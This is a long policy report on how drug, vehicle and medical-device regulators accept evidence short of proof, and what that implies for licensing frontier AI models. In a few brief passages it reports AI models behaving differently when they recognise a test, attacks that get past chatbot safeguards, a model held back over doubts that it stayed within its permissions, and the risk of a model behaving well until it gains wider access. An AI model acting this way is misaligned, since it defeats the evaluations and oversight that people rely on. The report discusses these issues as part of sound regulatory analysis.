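# What regulators in other domains accept in place of proof of safety, and what it implies for licensing frontier AI

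## Why regulators decide without proof of safety

In most countries a company needs a licence, called an approval or certificate in some fields, before it may sell a new medicine, fly passengers in a new type of aircraft or run a nuclear reactor. The regulator first studies evidence about the product, which always falls short of proof. For example, only a few thousand people may have tried a drug that millions will later take. Regulators therefore use an acceptance criterion, the test that evidence must meet before a product may enter use. The criterion applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after the maker has applied all the safeguards.

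A government that licensed the most capable AI models would face the same difficulty, and older fields are the obvious place to look for help. In its policy briefing *Mission critical* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute says that regulation in medicine, transport and food aims to keep harms proportionate, but cautions that AI has no perfect analogue.

### What a clean record shows

A car that completes a thousand test laps without crashing may still crash later. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed in 1972 that testing software can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* draws an exception from Dijkstra's own text: if a program accepts only a finite set of inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. Nobody can do this for a drug, a car or a language model, because nobody can list every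 patient, road or request that it will meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) concluded that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability in an AI model. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

A run of tests without failure still carries information, and a short calculation gives the amount. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of causing harm, and that n independent trials pass without any. The chance that one trial is harmless is 1 − p, so the chance of n harmless trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a run becomes. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary lies where

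(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a complication has not occurred in n patients, its risk is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. The rule is accurate even for small numbers of patients. For 20 patients it gives an upper limit of 15%, and the exact value is 14%. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which included a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the risk of such an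 injury could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

The rule gives a ceiling, and the true risk may be far lower or even zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this and adds that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several risks. For example, if none of n patients suffers either of two side effects, adding the two ceilings gives 6/n, but applying the rule directly to "either side effect" gives 3/n.

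### Two worked examples

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, the trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 1,000 (3/3,000). If the true risk were just below that and a million people took the drug, nearly a thousand of them would suffer liver failure. Ruling out risks above 1 in 10,000 would take a trial of 30,000 patients, again with no cases.

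Drug regulators acknowledge in their own guidelines that trials can miss rare harms. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with the United States and Japan, covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It uses the rule of three without naming it. If 100 patients take the drug for a year without a serious adverse event, the yearly risk of one is reasonably certain to be no more than 3%. The guideline anticipates about 1,500 patients in total, and trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The US Food and Drug Administration likewise accepts, in *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), that no set of trials before approval can be large enough to detect every safety problem. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues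 (2013) judged that the number of patients usually studied before approval is too small to evaluate the safety of medicines for chronic use.

The second example is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the American research organisation RAND. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013 over roughly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile counts as a trial, the required distance is 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which lowers the distance to about 272 million miles.

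And this is the cheapest case. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Success would also show only that the cars are no worse than people. Suppose that their true death rate is 20% below the human one. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement at all, with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take it five centuries. Commoner harms are much easier to test for. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury, two months' work for the same fleet, would be enough to match that. So road testing can settle the frequent harms and leaves the rare ones open, and deaths are among the rare ones. (The failure rates that aviation authorities demand of critical software are lower still, and further out of reach.)

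Kalra and Paddock concluded that, even with simulation and other methods, it may be impossible to establish the safety of driverless cars before the public starts using them. If the cars are safer than human drivers, each year of delay means more road deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) weighs the possibility that early use would help the cars improve faster and save more lives overall against the risk that one bad crash would turn the public against the whole industry.

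### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions resemble real use, and the product does not change. All three assumptions are doubtful in practice, more so for AI models than for drugs.

Trials are independent if the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of the next. A hundred cars with the same software share the same faults, so a hundred passes through one junction on one dry morning provide much less evidence than a hundred independent trials. Independence also fails when people look for weaknesses on purpose. Somebody who wants forbidden help from a chatbot keeps whatever wording works, so their requests are not random. The Singapore Consensus cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in service. A clean record on randomly drawn requests sets no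 upper limit on how often such attackers succeed.

Safety tests can miss harms that appear only under conditions the tests don't cover. A one-year trial, for example, cannot detect a harm that takes five years to develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' tests of AI models miss risks from use in new domains and on novel tasks. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

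The number n counts only trials of one formulation of a drug or one version of a program. Strictly, a software update resets it to zero unless the maker can show that the update does not affect the risk. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying changes in a self-driving car's performance would take many millions of miles. An AI system can change even without retraining, since test results may depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around the model. Tests remain useful, but the ceiling of 3/n applies only to one product in one set of conditions. Extending it to other conditions or a later version requires a further argument.

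### What a regulator can fix

A regulator or legislature has to decide what to do about a product whose risk is somewhere below 1 in 1,000, because no formula can settle the question. Either can set four things in advance: who bears the burden of proof, what evidence counts, how much risk is tolerable, and what happens after release.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the law sets the limit at a risk of 1 in 1,000, and a product has come through 300 trials without harm, which puts the ceiling on its risk at 1 in 100. The maker can't show that the risk is below the limit, and the regulator can't show that it is above. The product therefore stays off the market if the burden is on the maker, and stays on sale if the burden is on the regulator. For medicines in the United States, the burden is on the company, which must supply evidence that adequately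 characterises the drug's safety.

Rules of evidence cover the number of trials, their design and the degree of confidence. US law requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether a drug is safe, so it demands thorough testing but not certainty. Design matters because patients fall ill for many reasons, and without a comparison group it is hard to say whether the drug caused a given event. A placebo group shows the background rate of illness. The confidence level is also a choice. According to Kalra and Paddock, car makers sometimes settle for 50% confidence when they test components. At that level, the same car would need about 64 million miles instead of the 275 million.

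How much risk a regulator tolerates usually depends on the product's benefits. The FDA accepts less risk from a drug with fewer demonstrated benefits, and generally less uncertainty about that risk. For life-threatening diseases without a satisfactory treatment, it often approves drugs after smaller trials, knowing that it will be less sure of their side effects. Because uncertainty matters separately from the size of the risk, a regulator might reasonably accept a well-measured 1 in 100 chance of harm yet refuse a product whose risk is probably much smaller but could be as high as 1 in 20. AI companies have often set their own tolerance for risk implicitly, through their policies and practices. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

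Regulators can accept less evidence before release if they impose duties afterwards. When the 1995 drug guideline came into force, Japan accepted data from as few as 500 patients, where others expected about 1,500, because it required companies to keep monitoring for harm once the drug was on sale. The American and Japanese authorities would not approve a drug without results from patients treated for a full year, while the European Community let companies submit them after approval. For self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews, and requirements that change as knowledge grows.

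### What a licence for a frontier model might cover

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A licence for one might cover its training, its use inside the company, its release, or some combination of these, and the regulator would have different evidence for each. Before training there is no model to test, so the decision would have to rest on the developer's plans, security and past conduct. Internal use begins once the model exists, while the public has no access to it. This stage matters because developers now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. The Singapore Consensus lists ways to make outside authorities aware of internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds among its research priorities. A released model may be available through the developer's own servers, where the developer can still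 restrict or withdraw it, or it may be open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run its trained parameters and no one can recall the copies.

How much of the older regulators' practice would carry over to such a licence depends on four questions, and people who disagree about licensing mostly disagree about these. The first is whether tests predict what happens in use. If they don't, meeting a ceiling on risk in tests shows little about the risk in use. The second is whether harm can be caught and reversed. A drug regulator who accepts evidence from 1,500 patients relies on later reports of harm and on the power to take the drug off the market. That approach fails if the harm is sudden or hidden, or if the product can't be recalled. The third is what the remaining risk should be compared with. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers. The choice is less obvious for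 frontier models, and some companies count only marginal risk, the amount that a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. The fourth is who checks the evidence. The developer holds the model and much of the evidence about it, so putting the burden of proof on the developer achieves little if nobody outside the company can examine what it submits.

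## Drugs: trials before approval and surveillance after it

Drug regulators can block a drug from sale, and in the United States the FDA bases its decision on experiments that it requires the company to run. It approves a drug when the benefit–risk balance is favourable, meaning that it judges the expected benefits for a stated use to outweigh the known and suspected harms. A drug that sometimes damages the heart may be approved for advanced cancer but not for headaches.

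Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this pairing of compulsory tests with a veto "approval regulation". Many rules have only one of these. The FDA inspects food, but most new foods go on sale without its permission, as Carpenter (2024) points out in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's authority over testing comes from its veto, because companies follow its rules when they need the results to get approval.

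### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company that wants to try a new molecule on people must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application. It contains the results of laboratory and animal tests, details of manufacture and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board approves. The FDA can halt the trial at any later point.

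Trials then run in three phases. Phase 1 usually tests which doses people tolerate, in 20 to 80 participants who are often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for common side effects and early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. If none of 50 volunteers suffers a given harm, the upper limit on its risk is 6% by the rule of three. If none of 300 patients does, the limit falls to 1%. More people therefore receive the drug only after trials in smaller groups have lowered that limit.

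Since 1962 US law has also required "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled investigations that the drug works. Effectiveness matters to a decision about safety because a drug without benefits cannot justify any risk. According to the CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA must separately find that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

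The company submits everything in one very large file. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists review it, often reanalysing the data on individual patients, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites. Reviewers have no formula for combining the results, and they consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how large and certain the benefit is, and whether doctors can manage the risks. If they are not satisfied, the FDA sends the company a list of deficiencies, and the drug stays off the market until the company has dealt with them.

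The FDA approves a drug's label along with the drug. The FDA and the company agree on the label's wording, which sets out the approved uses, the doses and the warnings. The company may promote the drug only for the approved uses. Doctors may still prescribe it for others, so the FDA depends on a trained and licensed profession to keep actual use reasonable.

### One pivotal trial or two

The 1962 law uses the plural "investigations", and for decades the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials, the large trials on which approval mainly depends. In 1997 Congress allowed it to accept one plus confirmatory evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced that the FDA would now normally require one trial. Makary was FDA commissioner at the time, and Prasad headed its centre for biological products. Their examples of confirmatory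 evidence include the drug's biological mechanism, animal studies, results for a related disease and records of patients in ordinary care.

In June 2026 the FDA followed with a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. The draft is not binding, but the final version will replace guidance from 1998. The FDA justifies the change by citing progress in biology and the growing supply of good data. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company relying on a single trial will generally have to show either that the trial is "highly persuasive" or that the confirmatory evidence is strong.

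The second trial used to make a useless drug much less likely to pass. By convention, a trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a difference as large as the one observed, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. A useless drug therefore has a 2.5% chance, or 1 in 40, of appearing to help in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing to help in two independent trials.

How much this matters depends on what share of the drugs that reach the final trials work. Suppose that 10 out of 100 do, and that a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time. If each drug had one trial, 9 working drugs and about 2 of the 90 useless ones would pass, so roughly a fifth of the successes would be false. With two trials each, fewer than 1% would be false, though about one more working drug would fail. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 work. With one trial each, 45 of them and about 1 useless drug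 would pass, so under 3% of the successes would be false. A drug with good confirmatory evidence is likewise more likely to work going into its trial, so one trial can be enough.

The calculation leaves out mistakes in the trial itself. A second trial, with other investigators and other patients, can expose a flaw in the first that even a highly significant result would not reveal. The second trial also adds evidence on safety. Two trials that each give the drug to 1,500 patients can rule out harms more frequent than 1 in 1,000. If the company drops one and does not enlarge the other, the remaining trial can rule out only harms more frequent than 1 in 500.

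*Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports the further objection that the FDA had recently been rejecting drugs for lack of additional evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a lower default evidence requirement.

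The FDA has gone further for treatments that it cannot test on large groups. In November 2025 it outlined a "plausible mechanism" pathway for therapies tailored to individual patients. Approval under this pathway depends heavily on a sound explanation of why the treatment should work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes the draft guidance that followed in February. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) warns that safety data may be scarce when such drugs are approved, and advises companies to plan early how they will collect more.

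All this happened without any change to the words "substantial evidence". A legislature that wrote the same phrase into an AI law would let the regulator decide how much evidence to require and later revise that decision.

### What approval leaves to surveillance

Trials are too small to detect some harms, so regulators rely on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence of harm after a product enters use.

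The oldest method is the spontaneous report. Doctors and patients may tell the FDA about a suspected side effect, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, within 15 days if the effect is serious and missing from the label. Analysts then check whether any event turns up unusually often for one drug. Suppose the FDA holds 1,000 reports about a new drug, of which 20 mention liver failure, and 50,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 100 mention it. The reporting ratio is

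(20 / 1,000) ÷ (100 / 50,000) = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

If reports about the new drug had followed the general pattern, only 2 of the 1,000 would have mentioned liver failure. Instead 20 did, a ratio of 10. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 6 to 16. Analysts often follow up a ratio of 2 or more if there are at least three reports and a statistical test makes coincidence unlikely, and this drug would easily meet those criteria.

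A high reporting ratio is a signal, or a reason to investigate, but a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of liver failure by 10. The calculation leaves out the number of people who took the drug. Twenty cases among 10,000 users would be a risk of 1 in 500, and twenty among 10 million would be 1 in 500,000. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported, either. News coverage can produce a burst of reports, and patients who receive the drug may already have had diseased livers. The ratio also depends on the drug's other side effects. If the drug also caused nausea and patients sent in another 3,000 reports about that, liver failure would account for 20 of 4,000 reports, and the ratio would drop to 2.5 without any change in the danger to the liver.

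To measure the risk, investigators need to know how many people took the drug. The FDA's Sentinel system searches the insurance claims and medical records of many millions of patients. Suppose it finds 30 cases of liver failure among 100,000 users of the new drug and 10 among 100,000 users of an older drug for the same disease. The new drug is associated with 20 extra cases per 100,000 users, but it may not have caused them, because doctors may have given it to sicker patients. If investigators can't settle the question from the records, the FDA can order the company to carry out a further study or trial. It has had this power since 2007, though companies leave many such studies unfinished.

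The FDA can also restrict who gets a drug. In 1998 it approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, knowing that the drug causes severe birth defects. Only registered doctors and pharmacies could supply it, and women who might become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. If restrictions and new warnings aren't enough, the drug can come off the market, as the painkiller Vioxx did in 2004 after five years on sale.

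Accelerated approval lets a company supply part of the evidence of a drug's effectiveness after release. The FDA introduced it in 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, for serious diseases without good treatments. The company first shows that the drug improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. Patients can then have the drug while the company runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether it helps people live longer or feel better. According to Carpenter and Ezell, surrogates now support most or all approvals in some areas of medicine, and experts still disagree about whether this is wise.

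How well accelerated approval works depends on what happens when the confirmatory trial fails. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit. The company resisted withdrawal, and the approval lasted until 2023. By then Congress had passed a law that speeds up withdrawal and lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval is granted.

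### The case for an FDA for AI

In October 2026 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for AI to go through an approval process like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). In a podcast interview, he argued that a company can't sell a new drug without first convincing the FDA, which takes a great deal of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least as much (凤凰网, 2026, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*). OpenAI had just shelved its newest model because tests had raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, but under Hinton's proposal a less cautious company would have to convince a regulator before releasing a model.

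Hinton does not want to stop AI, which he considers impossible and undesirable given its uses in science, medicine and education. In a longer Chinese account of the interview, 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he compares regulation to a steering wheel more than to a brake. He wants the developer to bear the burden of proof, and he guesses that only a year or two may remain to prepare.

The best argument for this position is about incentives, and it holds even if today's tests are poor. A regulator is usually harder to satisfy than the company itself, so a company that needs approval runs experiments it would otherwise have skipped. In a report on lessons from the FDA, the AI Now Institute (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Carpenter adds that drug companies earn most from their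 newest products and so have to keep returning to the same regulator. A company that hides a bad result risks its future approvals. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they would need approval far more often.

Supporters can also point out that the FDA began without reliable tests. Carpenter and Ezell recount that in 1906 it had no veto over drugs, only the power to inspect them and remove them from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. European regulators once asked for less than the FDA but later moved towards its standards, so standards did not sink to those of the most lenient country.

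But although a legal requirement can create demand for a science of testing, researchers still have to develop it. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the FDA relied on advances in pharmacology and statistics, and that it took much of its thinking about phased trials from cancer researchers. Developing that science took most of a century for drugs, while Hinton allows a year or two for AI.

### Frontier AI against Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

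Carpenter and Ezell identify the conditions that have made approval regulation workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They wrote in 2024, and the conditions may still develop, so an unfavourable answer does not prove that licensing must fail.

The regulator needs an identifiable product. A drug is the same molecule in every packet, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model is much harder to identify, because a customer can train it further on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own, and either step can change the risk. Somebody has to decide which of these changes produce a new product, and whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. The FDA also weighs a drug's benefits and risks for the uses on its label, but a frontier model is general-purpose and has no comparable list of uses.

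The veto over an AI model also has to come earlier than drug approval does. A failed drug harms nobody on the shelf, but thieves can copy an unreleased model. Hinton observes in the same interview that a model stored as a file does nothing, and that the danger begins when the company runs it to test it. A veto over release would come too late to prevent that danger. The better parallel is the investigational new drug application, which comes before the first human dose.

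Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the condition that firms be identifiable. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, and they are well known. Carpenter and Ezell expected rising costs to keep the number small but recognized that more efficient methods could increase it. Hinton describes one such method, distillation, in which a small model learns from the full range of a large model's outputs and cheaply acquires much of its ability. But the businesses that use a model are far more numerous than its developers, and they often know too little about the model to test it properly.

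Drug-style approval depends most on measurable risk, and this is where frontier AI fits it worst. Drug reviewers know roughly what can go wrong. For liver damage, for example, they have standard blood tests, statistical models of its frequency and long experience of where it leads. For many of the harms that people fear from frontier AI, nobody can give a defensible probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has thought of. Developers employ red teams, testers who try to make a model misbehave, which Carpenter and Ezell compare to bank stress tests. None of the stress tests run before the 2008 financial crisis assumed a severe enough fall in house prices, and red teams likewise tend to look for what someone has already imagined. Frequent, visible failures such as faulty medical advice are easier to measure, because testers can count them in much the same way as side effects. A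 regulator could set evidence standards for those failures now, but would still have nothing comparable for catastrophes.

Testing has to be observable too. A company cannot easily hide a drug trial, because it needs the FDA's permission, hospitals, ethics boards and outside statisticians. An AI developer can test a model entirely on its own premises and may not record the results. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with banking, where US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

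A regulator must also be able to find out that a product exists. Secret drugs don't sell well because insurers pay only for drugs on their lists, but a company could profit from a secret AI model by using it internally. Very large training runs are still hard to conceal, because they occupy huge data centres for long periods and the owners of the computers could report them. Such reports would not cover models trained in countries that don't take part.

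The last condition is a supportive industry and society. Doctors decide who takes a drug, pharmacists check the prescription, insurers scrutinise the bill, and injured patients can sue. Most of these institutions developed alongside the FDA but outside it. AI has few equivalents. Anyone with an account can use a frontier model for almost anything, and the person harmed may be a third party who never used it.

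Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforcement and, above all, the gap between current AI tests and the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval relies on. They recommend that governments start with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, and learn from them. They concede that the worst harms could occur while governments are still learning and be hard to recover from.

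### Staged release with reporting duties

The drug system's gradual increase in exposure and its reporting duties would be the easiest parts to apply to frontier AI. A licensing scheme that borrowed them might work as follows.

A developer would apply for permission to test a new frontier model before running it, even internally. The application would include a security plan and a description of what the model can access. A small group of testers would then work with the model on isolated computers. If the results met criteria the regulator had set in advance, a few thousand vetted users would get access through the developer's servers, followed by the public. A downloadable version would come last, if at all, because nobody can recall it. The regulator could stop the process at any step.

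Each stage of release would lower the upper bound on the rate of serious failures, as each phase of a drug trial does, but even a low rate could mean many failures once a model is widely used. Suppose that users at the restricted stage give the model 300,000 tasks and a certain serious failure never occurs. By the rule of three, its rate is probably below 1 in 100,000. If the public then gives the model 100 million tasks a day, that failure could still occur up to 1,000 times a day. Testing with vetted users also reveals little about what criminals would do with the model. For both reasons, monitoring would have to continue after full release.

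Incident reporting for AI could be better than drug surveillance in one respect. The FDA rarely knows how many people took a drug when it reads a spontaneous report, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can count the tasks. If the developer had to report that count along with the incidents, the regulator could calculate a rate. The rate would still miss harms that nobody noticed or connected with the model, and there would be no count for open-weight models. The deadline for reporting serious incidents could be days, as it is for drug companies, and the duty to report would have to cover testing and internal use. Some scientists also want the public to see such reports. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, describes an open letter that demands the disclosure of AI breaches.

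As in accelerated approval, a regulator might also accept tests of dangerous capabilities as a surrogate for safety in use, on condition that the developer study the model's actual use and report by a fixed date. Makena was withdrawn four years after its failed trial, which is a reason to let such a licence expire automatically. The developer would then have to make the case for renewal, and would gain nothing from delay.

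A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that rules on testing before release are misdirected because they neglect how AI systems behave once people use them. Staged release answers much of this objection by making limited use part of the test. It protects less well against rare, very large harms, because the first case may be catastrophic, and against a model that behaves well until it has wider access.

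Testing AI models in stages also assumes that the model stays the same from one stage to the next. A company that alters a drug's molecule has a new drug and must start again with a new application. AI developers revise their models so often that, under the same rule, many versions would be obsolete before they reached the final stage.

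## Medical devices with machine learning: equivalence and changes agreed in advance

Makers of medical software also revise their products often, and US law does not require a full review each time. The FDA can accept a new device because it resembles one already on the market, and it can approve a plan for later changes when it approves the device. Both practices assume that evidence about one product still holds for another if the differences do not affect safety. Trials of version 1 and its record of harmless use can then count towards version 2.

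### Three routes onto the US market

The legal standard for devices is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its risks for its intended use, meaning its stated purpose, users and conditions. It is effective if a significant portion of its target patients will get clinically significant results. The three main routes to market differ in how the maker must show this.

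Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, such as heart valves. The maker must establish safety and effectiveness with evidence about that particular device, usually including a clinical trial. The FDA must also refuse approval if the maker's manufacturing methods break the agency's quality rules.

Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route, 510(k) clearance. The maker picks a predicate, a device already lawfully on the market, and shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The comparison covers intended use, technology and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The intended use must be the same, but the technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker doesn't have to show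 that its device is safe in its own right. Most of the assurance comes from the predicate, and the rest from general rules on manufacturing and labelling and any special rules for that type of device.

A new kind of device has no predicate. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can request De Novo classification, but must show that the general rules, with special controls for the new type if necessary, provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Once the FDA grants the request, other companies can use the device as a predicate.

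On September 5, 2026, the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which the agency does not consider comprehensive, had 1,614 entries. IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, found that 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5%) through De Novo and 21 (1.3%) through premarket approval. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the list up to the end of 2025, in which 1,376 of 1,430 devices, also 96.2%, had used 510(k).

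### IDx-DR: a trial and its descendants

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment prevents much of the harm. IDx-DR is a program that analyses photographs of a patient's retinas in an ordinary clinic. Without a specialist looking at the images first, it recommends seeing an eye specialist or retesting in 12 months, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough. Nothing comparable was on the market in 2018, so the FDA authorised it through its De Novo pathway.

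The company tested the program on patients in primary care and compared its results with an expert grading of their eyes. The two main measurements were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the program detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the program clears. A program that referred everybody would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so a useful test needs both to be high. The company set its thresholds before the trial, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, so it could not choose them to fit the results.

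IDx-DR reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and it could analyse the photographs of 96.1% of participants. At these rates, if 1,000 people with diabetes took the test and 238 had the eye disease, the same proportion as in the trial, the program would detect about 208 of them and miss 30. It would also send about 71 of the 762 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

The trial left some doubt about whether the true sensitivity met the 85% threshold. Only 198 participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The interval for specificity began at 88.3%, well above its threshold.

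Two later versions needed much less evidence because they relied on the 2018 trial. According to a copy of the record at the consultancy Innolitics, the company stated that its modifications in version 2.0 did not affect clinical performance, and the FDA cleared it as equivalent to the 2018 device. Version 2.3 followed in June 2022, with version 2.0 as its predicate. According to Innolitics' *K213037*, the company ran the new software on data from the 2018 trial and measured a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%.

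The FDA cleared AEYE-DS, a competitor to IDx-DR that detects the same disease, through 510(k) in November 2022, but its maker had to collect its own evidence. Innolitics' *K221183* lists a study of 531 people in which the device achieved 93.0% sensitivity and 91.4% specificity, against thresholds of 82% and 87%. The sensitivity threshold was lower than IDx-DR's, and the specificity threshold was higher.

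### Approving changes before the maker makes them

Makers can often improve an AI device by retraining it on new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. The maker can instead list planned changes in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without another submission.

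The FDA accepted the first such plans around 2020, and Congress explicitly authorised it to do so in December 2022. The agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it.

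The plan begins by describing the permitted modifications. The 2024 text recommends a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Typical entries are better accuracy after retraining, compatibility with another make of scanner, and improved performance for a group of patients the device already covers. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will happen automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

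In the modification protocol, the maker describes how it will develop, test and release each change. This includes how it will collect new data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks, and tell users about the update. The maker must keep test data separate from training data, and should generally gather the two at different sites. It compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If a version fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the result and does not release the change.

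The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and then of all the changes together, because changes that are harmless separately may be harmful in combination. For example, a manufacturer might make an alarm less sensitive to small fluctuations and also connect it to a new sensor with a weaker signal. Each change might pass its own test, but together they could stop the alarm from sounding when a patient needs help.

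One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the program to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. Suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker could not release a retrained version with a sensitivity of 86%, but could release one at 89% with far fewer false alarms if the test was large enough to rule out a true sensitivity below 88%.

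A plan may not cover changes to the device's intended use, so a program that helps doctors assess skin lesions needs a new submission before its maker can offer it to patients to use themselves. Even a listed change needs a new submission if the maker departs from the protocol, for instance by judging the results against a different reference standard. Selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. Perhaps partly for these reasons, the plans are still uncommon. According to IntuitionLabs, 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included one.

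Equivalence plays a smaller role in the European Union, where it is not a general route to market. Notified bodies, which are independent organisations that governments designate, certify all but the lowest-risk devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a maker may rely on clinical data from an equivalent device, but the two must match clinically, technically and biologically. The maker also needs sufficient access to the other device's data, which favours companies that build on their own products.

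The EU is closer to the United States on planned changes. Under its AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system that keeps learning after release does not need a new assessment for changes the provider set out at the first one. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the device rules that would let manufacturers agree on change plans with notified bodies and end the five-year limit on certificates. It would also move medical devices out of the part of the AI Act that applies the high-risk requirements to them directly. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

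### Devices built on language models

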